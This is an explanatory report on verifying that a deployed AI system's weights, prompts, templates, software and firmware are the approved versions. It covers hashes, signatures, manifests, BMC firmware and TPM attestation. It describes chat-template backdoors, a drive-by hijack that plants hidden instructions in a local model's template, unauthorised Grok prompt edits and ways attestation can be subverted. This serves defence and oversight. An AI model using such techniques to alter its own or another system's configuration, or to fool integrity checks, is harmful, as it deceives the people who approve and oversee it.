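# Verifying that an AI system's software and weights are the approved ones: firmware, patch history, scanner logs and attestation

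## What is checked, and why a machine's own report is weak evidence

Verifying a deployed AI system means establishing which model, settings and software are running on a machine, and whether they match the approved ones. The approval might come from a hospital's safety board, a regulator or a company's own engineers, and it usually rests on tests of one particular version. If the machine later runs a different version, the test results no longer apply.

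Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for them on behalf of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. One of its examples is a healthcare system that refuses to send electronic records to a computer not known to be in a good state, "for some value of 'good'". That qualification is important for AI because a language model is a huge set of numbers that no one can check by reading, and small changes in the settings around it can change its answers a lot.

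Suppose a group of clinics uses a language model to summarise patient records and draft letters. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, take up 140 GB, which the group stores in 30 files. The group leases a server from a hosting company and runs the model on its eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. Staff tested and approved the whole system. Six months later, somebody asks whether the system now in use is still the one they tested.

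### The layers of a deployed system

The weights are the obvious thing to check. Someone could replace the whole model by replacing all 30 files, or make a subtler edit that changes only a few answers. Checking the files on disk is not enough, because the server runs the model from a copy in memory. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* describes an attack on GPU memory that cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

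The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes the answers. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation. The chat template is a small program that puts the conversation into the format the model learned in training. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that tune a model for a particular job. Sampling settings control how the system picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the probabilities the model computes. The configuration also includes the numerical precision and the serving code, which receives requests and runs the model.

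A malicious chat template can change a model's answers even when the weights are exactly as the developer made them, yet people tend to treat parts like the template as routine details. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested such templates on eighteen models. Accuracy on the questions that triggered the hidden change fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on ordinary questions. The attacker needs no access to the victim's server, only the ability to publish a modified copy of the model where others will download it. The automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, flagged nothing. If the clinic group had taken its model from a third party's repackaged copy, a check of the weights alone would have missed a malicious template.

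Faults in the serving code can do similar damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces poor answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another was in the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. A rewrite of the token-picking code exposed this bug, which sometimes produced completely wrong candidates for the next token, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. It also came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

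Hardware can affect an AI system's answers, so a changed answer does not by itself prove that anyone has changed the software. *Greedy decoding*, in which the system always takes the most probable token, should give the same output every time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this method with twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the combinations, and answers could differ in length by up to 9,000 tokens. At 32 bits, accuracy hardly varied. The model was small and produced long chains of reasoning, in which tiny rounding differences have time to grow, so short summaries of patient records may well vary less.

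The serving code runs on top of the operating system and the drivers it uses to control the GPUs. A driver update can change the arithmetic slightly. Control of the operating system is a larger worry, because whoever has it can read and rewrite everything that runs on top, including the loaded weights and the program an administrator uses to inspect them.

Firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips, runs before the operating system or beneath it. Some of a server's firmware is in the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators control the server remotely even when it is switched off. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, reports from its own research that attackers could plant code in a BMC that survives a reinstallation of the operating system and persists from one tenant of a leased server to the next. Eclypsium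 sells protection against such attacks, but the concern applies directly to the clinic group, which knows nothing about who leased its machine before. Whoever controls such code can use it to change the software that runs above it, even if the code itself never alters an answer. A flaw in the chips, which lie beneath the firmware, undermines any assurance that depends on them.

### Grok in 2025

The best-known cases of a model's behaviour changing without a change to its weights involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

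In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users could see the prompt because xAI kept it visible, and the company removed the line after they pointed it out.

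The second case was more public. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints xAI's statement in full. According to the statement, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not say who had made the change or how they got past the review.

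Outsiders could examine only Grok's answers. Newsday (2025) quotes Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a paragraph about South Africa. Because the replies made nearly identical points whatever the question, she concluded that someone had hard-coded them. She was essentially right, though she could not have determined from the outputs which layer had changed. The company explained the modification nearly two days after it was made.

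The July incident was different, because xAI described no unauthorised act. Late on 7 July an update to code upstream of the bot brought back old instructions that the company had meant to retire. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

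All of this comes from xAI, and nobody outside the company could compare the weights before and after. The account is plausible because the trouble started each time with a change to Grok's instructions, and xAI dealt with it by reversing that change. If the account is true, an inspector who checked only Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong all three times.

### Three questions that people run together

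"Is the system all right?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the system is the approved version. Suppose the clinic group approved the second release of its serving software, but the server is still running the first. The server fails this check even if every file is just as the developer shipped it. The second is whether anyone has altered the system since its approval. The server may have the right release but an edited system prompt, which is roughly what happened to Grok in May.

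The remaining meaning is whether the approved version is any good, which a comparison with an approved copy cannot show. If someone at xAI had compared the July code with the release its engineers had just put out, the two would presumably have matched. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a clearer case, in which three authorised changes together made the company's coding tool worse in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies, and changed how the tool handled older material in a conversation. A bug in the third change made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning. The bug got past several human and automated code reviews as well as the tests. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the line about length, but a broader set of tests later showed a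 3% drop for two models.

Integrity checks answer the first two questions. A perfect match tells the clinic group that it is running what it approved, mistakes included.

### The terms of the trade

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the clinic group can reduce a weight file of nearly 5 GB to 64 characters.

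A *digital signature* ties data to whoever holds a secret key. The holder computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the model's developer signs the list of 30 hashes, the clinic group can tell the genuine list from a forged one. But a signature does not expire just because the software is old, so someone can carry out a *downgrade* by replacing a component with an older, validly signed version that has known flaws.

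To check a signature, the checker needs a public key it can trust. A *certificate chain* is a series of signed statements, each authenticating the next key, that begins with a key the checker already accepts. The clinic group doesn't independently know the key inside its third GPU, but the manufacturer can use its main key to sign a statement authenticating a production key, then use the production key to sign one authenticating the key in that GPU.

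A *measurement* is a hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before it runs and kept as evidence. For example, the server's firmware hashes the program that loads the operating system before starting it. A measurement is only useful when compared with a *reference value*, which is the measurement that the approved version should give. The clinic group hashes its system prompt on the day of approval, and later measurements have to match that hash. Birkholz and colleagues also allow looser comparisons, such as a rule that accepts any driver from a certain version onwards.

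Every check relies on some component that it doesn't verify. This component is called the *root of trust*, and it is usually a key and some code fixed in a chip, such as the security chip on the clinic group's server. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted."

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what was loaded into it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory, which is meant to protect data and code even when the operating system is compromised. If the clinic group ran its model inside a TEE, the hosting company's administrators should not be able to read patient notes in the server's memory.

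### Why the machine's own word counts for little

The quickest way to check what a server is running is to type a command that displays a version number. But software on that server generates the number, and anyone who controls the software can make it print whatever they like.

Intruders have faked machines' reports about their own software outside AI. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins to devices that companies use for remote access to their networks. Malware showed administrators a convincing upgrade and a new version number while the old version kept running. The intruders also deleted log entries and altered the device's built-in list of correct hashes so that the changed files would pass. Reference values are therefore of little use if they are stored on the machine being inspected. The US cybersecurity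 agency CISA analysed further malware for the same make of device and also found functions for manipulating integrity checks and tampering with logs.

A device's own checks still have some value. Wolfram and colleagues report that Ivanti and its customers discovered the intrusions partly through the integrity checker that Ivanti supplies. An alarm from such a checker deserves attention because an intruder has no obvious reason to raise one, but a clean result is weak evidence because it is what an intruder would arrange.

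The remedy is to take evidence from a source that the suspect component cannot alter. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, claims about a component normally come from an earlier layer, which measures each new layer before it starts. The new layer must have no way to alter the result. Remote attestation builds on this by sending signed measurements to a distant checker. The same reasoning gives a rough ranking for the clinic group. A version number from the serving software is the weakest evidence. A hash that the server's operating system computes is better, provided that nobody has compromised the operating system. A hash of the same files that an administrator computes on a separate, clean machine is better still. Similarly, log copies that another machine received earlier are stronger evidence than local logs, because an intruder on the server can delete only the local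 ones.

A model's output about itself belongs at the bottom of the ranking. During the May incident, Grok generated a reply to one user stating that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. This text came from the system that had just malfunctioned, and no record supported it, however apt it sounded. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* describes a user who appeared to have got a version of Grok to print its own system prompt, but Willison could not rule out that the system had searched the web and returned the prompt of a different version.

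### Who is inspecting

How far anyone can move away from the machine's own word depends on who they are.

An owner with full access can inspect nearly everything in a server. The owner can hash the files, start the server from a clean disk, examine much of the firmware and open the case. The parts that can't be inspected are mostly inside the chips, and even the owner has to rely on the manufacturer for those.

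The customer of a remote service sees only its answers and whatever evidence the operator chooses to share, such as published prompts. These may be incomplete or out of date. When xAI quoted the instructions behind the July incident, Willison found that one of the sentences was missing from its published prompt history. He attributed the omission to manual publishing and urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automation would make forgotten updates less likely, but customers would still have to trust the operator that the published text is the text in use. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page dated the last prompt update to 2 September, but a reader could not tell whether the live prompt had changed since then.

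Verification is hardest for an outside auditor who distrusts the operator. The auditor may get into the building and read the files, but the operator has had time to prepare and could present an approved server while a different one handles the real requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists among the threats to any regulation of AI in use that the company running a model may subvert attestation or lie about which model it has deployed. Ansari rates twenty methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but none of the twenty is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. Many outsiders cannot inspect the site at all. In July 2025, members of Congress could only ask xAI which checks it had put in place after the May incident, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's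 office.

The clinic group is partly an owner and partly a customer. It installed the weights, the configuration and the operating system, so it has an owner's access to them. For the BMC, the rest of the firmware and the physical machine, it is closer to a customer, because it depends on what the hosting company will disclose or the lease allows. If a health regulator checks the clinic group's records, the regulator is the outside auditor and has to treat both the clinic group and the hosting company as untrusted.

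## Recording what should be installed: hashes, signatures and manifests

The best time to record reference values is the day of approval, before anyone has had a reason or a chance to change anything. The clinic group starts with its weights, running SHA-256 over each of the 30 files and writing the results into a *manifest*, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash. The manifest is about 3 kilobytes. It also specifies which files belong to the model, so missing or extra files count as mismatches, just as altered ones do.

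Most of the time spent hashing goes to reading the files. At 2 GB per second, reading 140 GB takes 70 seconds, but slower storage can take much longer. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) used 140 GB of test data on a cloud disk that delivered about 130 MB per second. Hashing the data in a separate pass after the download added about 20 minutes, or 53%, while hashing it as it arrived added less than 0.1% because the processor could hash much faster than the disk could write.

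An inspector in a hurry might hash only a few files. If someone has altered one file out of 30, hashing three at random catches it one time in ten. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, give the general formula. If someone has altered m of N pieces and the inspector checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Keeping that chance steady requires k to grow in proportion to N/m. Sampling is therefore least likely to catch a small, careful edit, which is the kind most worth catching.

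A single flipped bit changes the whole hash. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit in the usual text encoding, but the SHA-256 hash of the first begins 2cf24dba and that of the second begins 185f8db3. The effect of a flipped bit on a model weight can be tiny or enormous. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, flipping its last bit gives about 0.504, while flipping the top bit of its exponent gives roughly 1.7 × 10^38. The whole hash changes in both cases, so a mismatch shows that the file is different but not whether the difference is serious.

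If the developer lists unsigned hashes on the same page as the files, an intruder who can replace the files can probably replace the hashes too. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the general point that a recorded hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes". A signature adds proof of origin, because an intruder would need the developer's secret key to forge one, and the download server never has to hold that key.

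The clinic group should also sign a manifest with its own key to show which weights it approved, since the developer's signature only shows where the weights came from. It should keep both the key and a copy of the manifest away from the server.

### The OpenSSF format and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that accompanies the model. It lists all the files with their hashes, has room for annotations, and includes one signature over the entire list. The model's own files are unchanged, so the method works with any format. The signer can use an existing key, a company certificate or Sigstore, an open-source signing service that means developers don't have to protect a secret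 key for years.

Signing through Sigstore works as follows, according to the project's own *Taming the Wild West of ML*:

1. The developer, or the developer's automated training system, logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived token.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
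3. The signing tool hashes the files, builds the list and signs it.
4. The tool enters the signature and the certificate in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions.
5. Anyone can check the signature later, even after the certificate has expired, with the help of proof that the log contains the entry.

The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that the tool verifies a model by first checking the signature, then hashing the files again and comparing the hashes with the signed list. The person verifying has to state whose signature they expect, because otherwise a valid signature from a stranger would pass. IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, gives customers an IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service to enter.

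The scheme moves the risk from long-lived keys to logins. Someone who steals a token can create signatures in its owner's name, although normally only for a short time. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access. Developers can find signatures they did not make in the public log, but only if someone checks it.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's security team has experimented with signing models automatically when people upload them to Kaggle, its model-sharing site, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

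Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models verifies checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the customer as a separate procedure. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that enforcement was still manual at the point where a server downloads its model, and has proposed building it into KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. Under the proposal's strict setting, the server will not start if the signature is wrong. It also will not start if the signature is missing, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete it.

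Even this strict setting would accept a downgrade if it checked only the signer, so the clinic group's manifest has to specify the model and version.

### Bills of materials and manifests for firmware

A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a piece of software with their versions and suppliers. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both now have fields for models and training datasets, and people call a bill that includes these an AI bill of materials. When someone discovers a flaw in a software library, the clinic group can check the bill to see whether its server uses that library.

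A bill of materials is a declaration, though, and its author can get it wrong. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built a cluster of machines that reads the bill before loading a model. The cluster refused a model signed with a key it trusted because the bill declared a licence that the site did not allow. The signature check alone would have let the model in. But if the supplier had falsely declared an allowed licence, the model would presumably have passed.

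For firmware and drivers, the clinic group has to get trustworthy reference values from the manufacturer. If it hashed the firmware on its leased server itself, it would record whatever the previous tenant had left there. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a common format for publishing these values, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). The format was still a draft in March 2026, in its tenth version, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

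NVIDIA publishes signed reference integrity manifests for its GPU drivers and firmware. A checker fetches the manifest for the installed version, verifies NVIDIA's signature and compares the manifest's values with the measurements the GPU reports. A match shows that the driver is a genuine NVIDIA release, but the clinic group still has to decide which versions it will accept.

Some developers also want the manifest to control where a model may run. The company OPAQUE has published a format that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

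### What the signed list leaves out

The OpenSSF format can cover every file in a release, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only the weights or the packaged program, while people go on editing templates and other accompanying files. The paper's attack works through these unsigned files. It fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the server verifies all of it when running the model, but according to the paper this is rare on open model platforms.

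A developer's signature also can't cover what the clinic group adds later. These are the parts that most often go missing from a manifest:

| Component | Who can supply the reference value | A change that a hash of the weights would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Model developer | Drug names split in a way the model never learned |
| Chat template | Model developer | A hidden instruction in every conversation |
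| Adapters | Whoever trained them | An extra adapter loaded at start-up |
| System prompt | The clinic group | An edited line, as with Grok in May 2025 |
| Launch settings | The clinic group | Lower numerical precision, or different sampling |

The last two are short pieces of text, so hashing them takes no noticeable time. People leave them out because they expect to adjust them, and an operator who edits the system prompt every week may not want to sign a new manifest each time. But each edit produces a system that nobody has approved, and a manifest that omits these items would not reveal the sort of change that caused trouble at xAI.

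A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw allowed an attacker to plant hidden instructions in a model's chat template. NemoClaw runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, inside a restricted environment on a developer's machine. It can use a model on the same machine through Ollama, a program for running models locally. In August 2026, Itach and Luz disclosed in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that NemoClaw's setup disabled one of Ollama's defences. If the user visited a malicious web page, the page could take control of the local model server and alter the template. The attacker needed no account on the machine and no other access to it.

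The instructions stayed in place for all later conversations, and the model's name, size and displayed details looked the same as before. The flaw, CVE-2026-65105, has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* found no reports of real attacks as of the disclosure. NVIDIA has patched the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

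The attack does not change the weights, so their hashes would still match. A manifest that included the template would have exposed the change only if somebody had compared the manifest's record with the template in use on the server. Checking the original download again would have found nothing, because the change came after installation.

### Why an honest copy may not match

Many people run a converted copy of a model instead of the files its developer released. Even splitting the same weights into 20 files instead of 30 changes every hash. *Quantisation* changes the weights themselves, storing each one with fewer bits. At about 4 bits per weight, the clinic group's model would shrink from 140 GB to roughly 40 GB and need fewer GPUs, but none of the developer's 30 hashes would match the new files.

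Volunteers and small companies make most of these copies, commonly in a format called GGUF, which puts the weights and the chat template in one file. One hash then covers both, but it comes from whoever converted the file. If the converter signs the file, the signature proves who made it, but not that it is a faithful copy of the original.

In principle, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough information to do this reliably. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148 of them, but none of the collections recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type used to make the conversion program.

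That environment affects the result because the conversion involves rounding. The program groups weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the bytes it writes. Two ordinary computers, given the same model and settings, produced different files in three of the four formats tested. One compiler setting made the files match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality.

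Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files from four collections. They could reproduce one using only what the publisher's description disclosed, and seven after they supplied the compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model. For another, older model, they made four honest rebuilds and got three different results, none of which matched the published file, so a mismatch of this kind is not evidence of tampering.

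Only an exact match rules out hidden edits by a dishonest converter. If an inspector allowed small differences and looked only for suspicious ones, about two million small, scattered edits to one 1.5-billion-parameter model could pass as ordinary variation. Worse, a few well-chosen edits made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical tests detected them.

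The clinic group can avoid most of the problem by doing its own conversion from the signed original model. It should record the conversion program's version and settings, test the converted model, and use the hashes of the converted files as its reference values. Using a copy converted by a stranger requires much more trust, even if many people have downloaded it.

### Where the reference value comes from

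All of this assumes that the developer signed the right files. In 2020, intruders in the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, added a backdoor to an update. The company signed the update as usual, so it passed every signature check, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

The same could happen with a model. In announcing model signing, Google (2025) promises trustworthy models "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Software registries have a similar gap. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out that a release pushed with a stolen login token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

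Some publishers now add a signed statement of *provenance*, which names the source code and the automated process that built the release. This makes a stolen signing key less useful, because a release built on the thief's own computer would lack the right statement. An intruder inside the build process can still produce a malicious release with a valid signature and provenance statement.

Reading a program's source code may not be enough to rule out a backdoor, as Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the program that the machine runs. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Someone reading the login program's source would find nothing wrong, but could see the trick in the compiler's source.

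So Thompson added a second trick. The compiler also recognises its own source code and, when compiling it, inserts both tricks into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace of them from the source, because compiling the clean source with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler. Reading the source of every program on the machine would not reveal the attack.

David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. His method, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source to test the suspect one:

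1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result works as that source code specifies, although its bytes differ from the suspect's because another compiler produced them.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean and was originally built by compiling its own source with itself, the new copy should be identical to it. If the suspect contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, because the trick could not get into the new copy. The second compiler can be slow or full of unrelated bugs, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small one that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code,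 so somebody still has to read the source.

Wheeler's comparison works only if the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Supporters of *reproducible builds* aim to achieve this for ordinary software by removing accidental differences, such as timestamps and folder names, and recording the build environment so that others can recreate it. Liu and Tsai note that in one recent release of Debian, a major version of the Linux operating system, more than 96% of the packages were identical in repeated test builds. When several independent groups rebuild a package and get the published hash, an attacker would have to corrupt all of their build systems to go unnoticed.

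The clinic group can benefit from this for its operating system and perhaps for its serving software. Most firmware comes without source code, so outsiders cannot rebuild it.

### Why nobody rebuilds the weights

An auditor can rarely check weights by repeating the training run and comparing hashes, as one might check a program by recompiling it. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again, because the format can't hold the extra digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1.

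During training, thousands of GPUs each compute part of every update, and the system adds the parts together. The order of addition can depend on which parts arrive first, how many GPUs are in use and which version of the software divides up the work. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a difference in the last digit at step ten can spread to every weight by the end. Hardware also fails during long runs, and engineers then restart from a saved copy, sometimes with a different number of machines. Training software offers deterministic modes that help on identical hardware, but they usually slow training somewhat.

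The auditor would also need the training data, which most developers do not release, and a lot of money. Meta reported that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about 7 million GPU-hours. Assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour, repeating it would cost about $14 million. Even a perfect match would not show that the weights were safe, because an exact rerun on poisoned data would reproduce the poisoned model.

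## Inspecting the firmware of an AI server

The clinic group's manifest covers files on a disk. Before the server reads those files, firmware in dozens of chips has run, and some of it can change what the files do. Firmware is also harder to check than a file, because each chip stores its own copy and the easiest way to read it is to query the chip.

### What firmware a GPU server contains

A computer may hold tens or even hundreds of small controllers with their own firmware, as Regenscheid notes in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2017). NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers a server with eight GPUs like the clinic group's, lists separate firmware versions for the BMC, the network cards, the switches that carry data between components, and the six power supplies. Updating the BMC alone takes almost 25 minutes.

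These are the kinds that matter most to an inspector:

| Firmware | Normal job | What an attacker who controlled it could read or change |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI (successor to the BIOS) | Starts the main processors and loads the operating system | Anything that loads later, including the operating system |
| BMC | Lets administrators manage the server remotely | Power, screen, keyboard, start-up settings and other firmware; on some servers, main memory |
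| Processor microcode | Adjusts how the main processors carry out instructions | The result of any instruction, though processors normally accept only updates signed by their manufacturer |
| GPU firmware | Starts the GPU and manages its work | Weights, prompts and answers in the GPU's memory |
| Network card firmware | Sends and receives data | Unencrypted traffic, and sometimes main memory |
| Drive firmware | Stores and returns data | Any unencrypted file |

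Network cards and drives can often read and write main memory without involving the main processors. The operating system can restrict this, but only if someone has turned the restriction on. In principle, a malicious drive could also send the approved weights to a program that computes hashes and send altered weights to the serving software, although it would have to tell the two programs' read requests apart.

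Microcode is unusual because the processor loses it whenever the power goes off. The UEFI or the operating system reloads it at each start, so an inspector has to look for the stored copy in the UEFI or the operating system.

### Why reinstalling the operating system doesn't help

If the clinic group suspected an intrusion, wiping the disks and reinstalling everything would leave a malicious BMC in place. Moore (2026) explains in *Lights Out* that reinstalling the operating system writes only to the server's disks, while the BMC's firmware, settings and user accounts are on a separate flash chip. Replacing the disks doesn't change that chip either. Nor does switching off the server or unplugging it, because the BMC runs on standby power and flash memory keeps its contents without any power.

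A firmware update should replace compromised firmware, but the BMC often installs the update itself and then reports its own version. Malware called iLOBleed exploited this on Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers, whose BMCs are called iLO. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the security company Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020. The malware survived reinstallations of the operating system and showed administrators a fake update screen when they tried to replace the firmware.

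Security software on the server is unlikely to detect any of this. It runs on the operating system, and InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) notes that such tools may have little visibility into the layer below.

### Secure boot and measured boot

People often confuse *secure boot* and *measured boot*, which both operate while a server starts. Secure boot runs a program only if it has a valid signature from an accepted key. Measured boot hashes each program before running it and records the hash, but it runs the program whatever the hash is.

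Secure boot can stop an attack, but it gives an inspector little evidence. If secure boot was on when the server started, everything that ran presumably had a valid signature, but an older signed version would still have been allowed to run. Measured boot records which version ran and whether secure boot was on, though it doesn't block anything.

An intruder who takes control of a server's BMC may be able to switch off secure boot. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers took control of a BMC, used it to change settings in the server's UEFI flash chip, and confirmed in a test that this could disable secure boot. An inspector who relied on a policy document stating that all servers use secure boot would not have detected the change.

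### The TPM's extend rule

Measured boot keeps its record in a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security chip usually on the server's main board. The TPM has at least 24 registers for measurements, according to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*. Register 0 covers the firmware's code, register 4 the program that loads the operating system, and register 7 the secure boot settings.

During start-up, software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only *extend* a register, which works like this:

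new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two values end to end. Suppose a server starts in three steps and puts the three measurements, m₁, m₂ and m₃, in one register. The register begins at zero, so its final value is H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃).

As a simple example, suppose every measurement is a two-digit number and the "hash" is the remainder after dividing the four joined digits by 97.

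| Component | Measurement | Joined digits | New register |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEFI | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 17 | 4117 | 43 |
| Operating system kernel | 62 | 4362 | 94 |

If somebody replaces the boot loader with a malicious one whose measurement is 23, the register goes from 41 to 49 and then to 15. The order also matters, since measuring the kernel before the boot loader would give 87.

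The malicious boot loader might try to hide by sending the TPM an extra measurement that brings the register back to 94. This is easy with the toy hash, because a measurement of 49 would work. With SHA-256, the attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find a measurement that works, which is infeasible. The malicious loader also can't undo the measurement of itself, because the UEFI sent that measurement to the TPM before the loader started.

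### Replaying the event log

A final value of 94 doesn't tell an inspector what ran. The server therefore also keeps an *event log*, which lists the measurements in order with a description of each. The log is in ordinary memory, where an intruder can edit it, so the inspector has to test it against the TPM:

1. Obtain the log and the register values, with the TPM's signature on the values.
2. Start from zero and apply the extend rule to each measurement in the log.
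3. Compare the result with the register. If they differ, the log is wrong.
4. If they match, compare each measurement in the log with its reference value.

In the example with the malicious boot loader, the register holds 15. If the attacker edits the log to show the approved boot loader's value of 17, the replay gives 94, and the inspector sees that it doesn't match the register. If the attacker leaves the log alone, the replay gives 15, but the inspector sees that the log's entry of 23 doesn't match the approved boot loader.

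Real logs are much longer. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces a log from an ordinary Linux machine, in which 136 entries went into the registers. Some inspectors skip the log and compare only the final register values with those of a known good machine. Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) warns that this is fragile, because some measurements change at every start or differ between identically configured machines. With a verified log, the inspector can check the entry for secure boot and ignore entries that don't matter.

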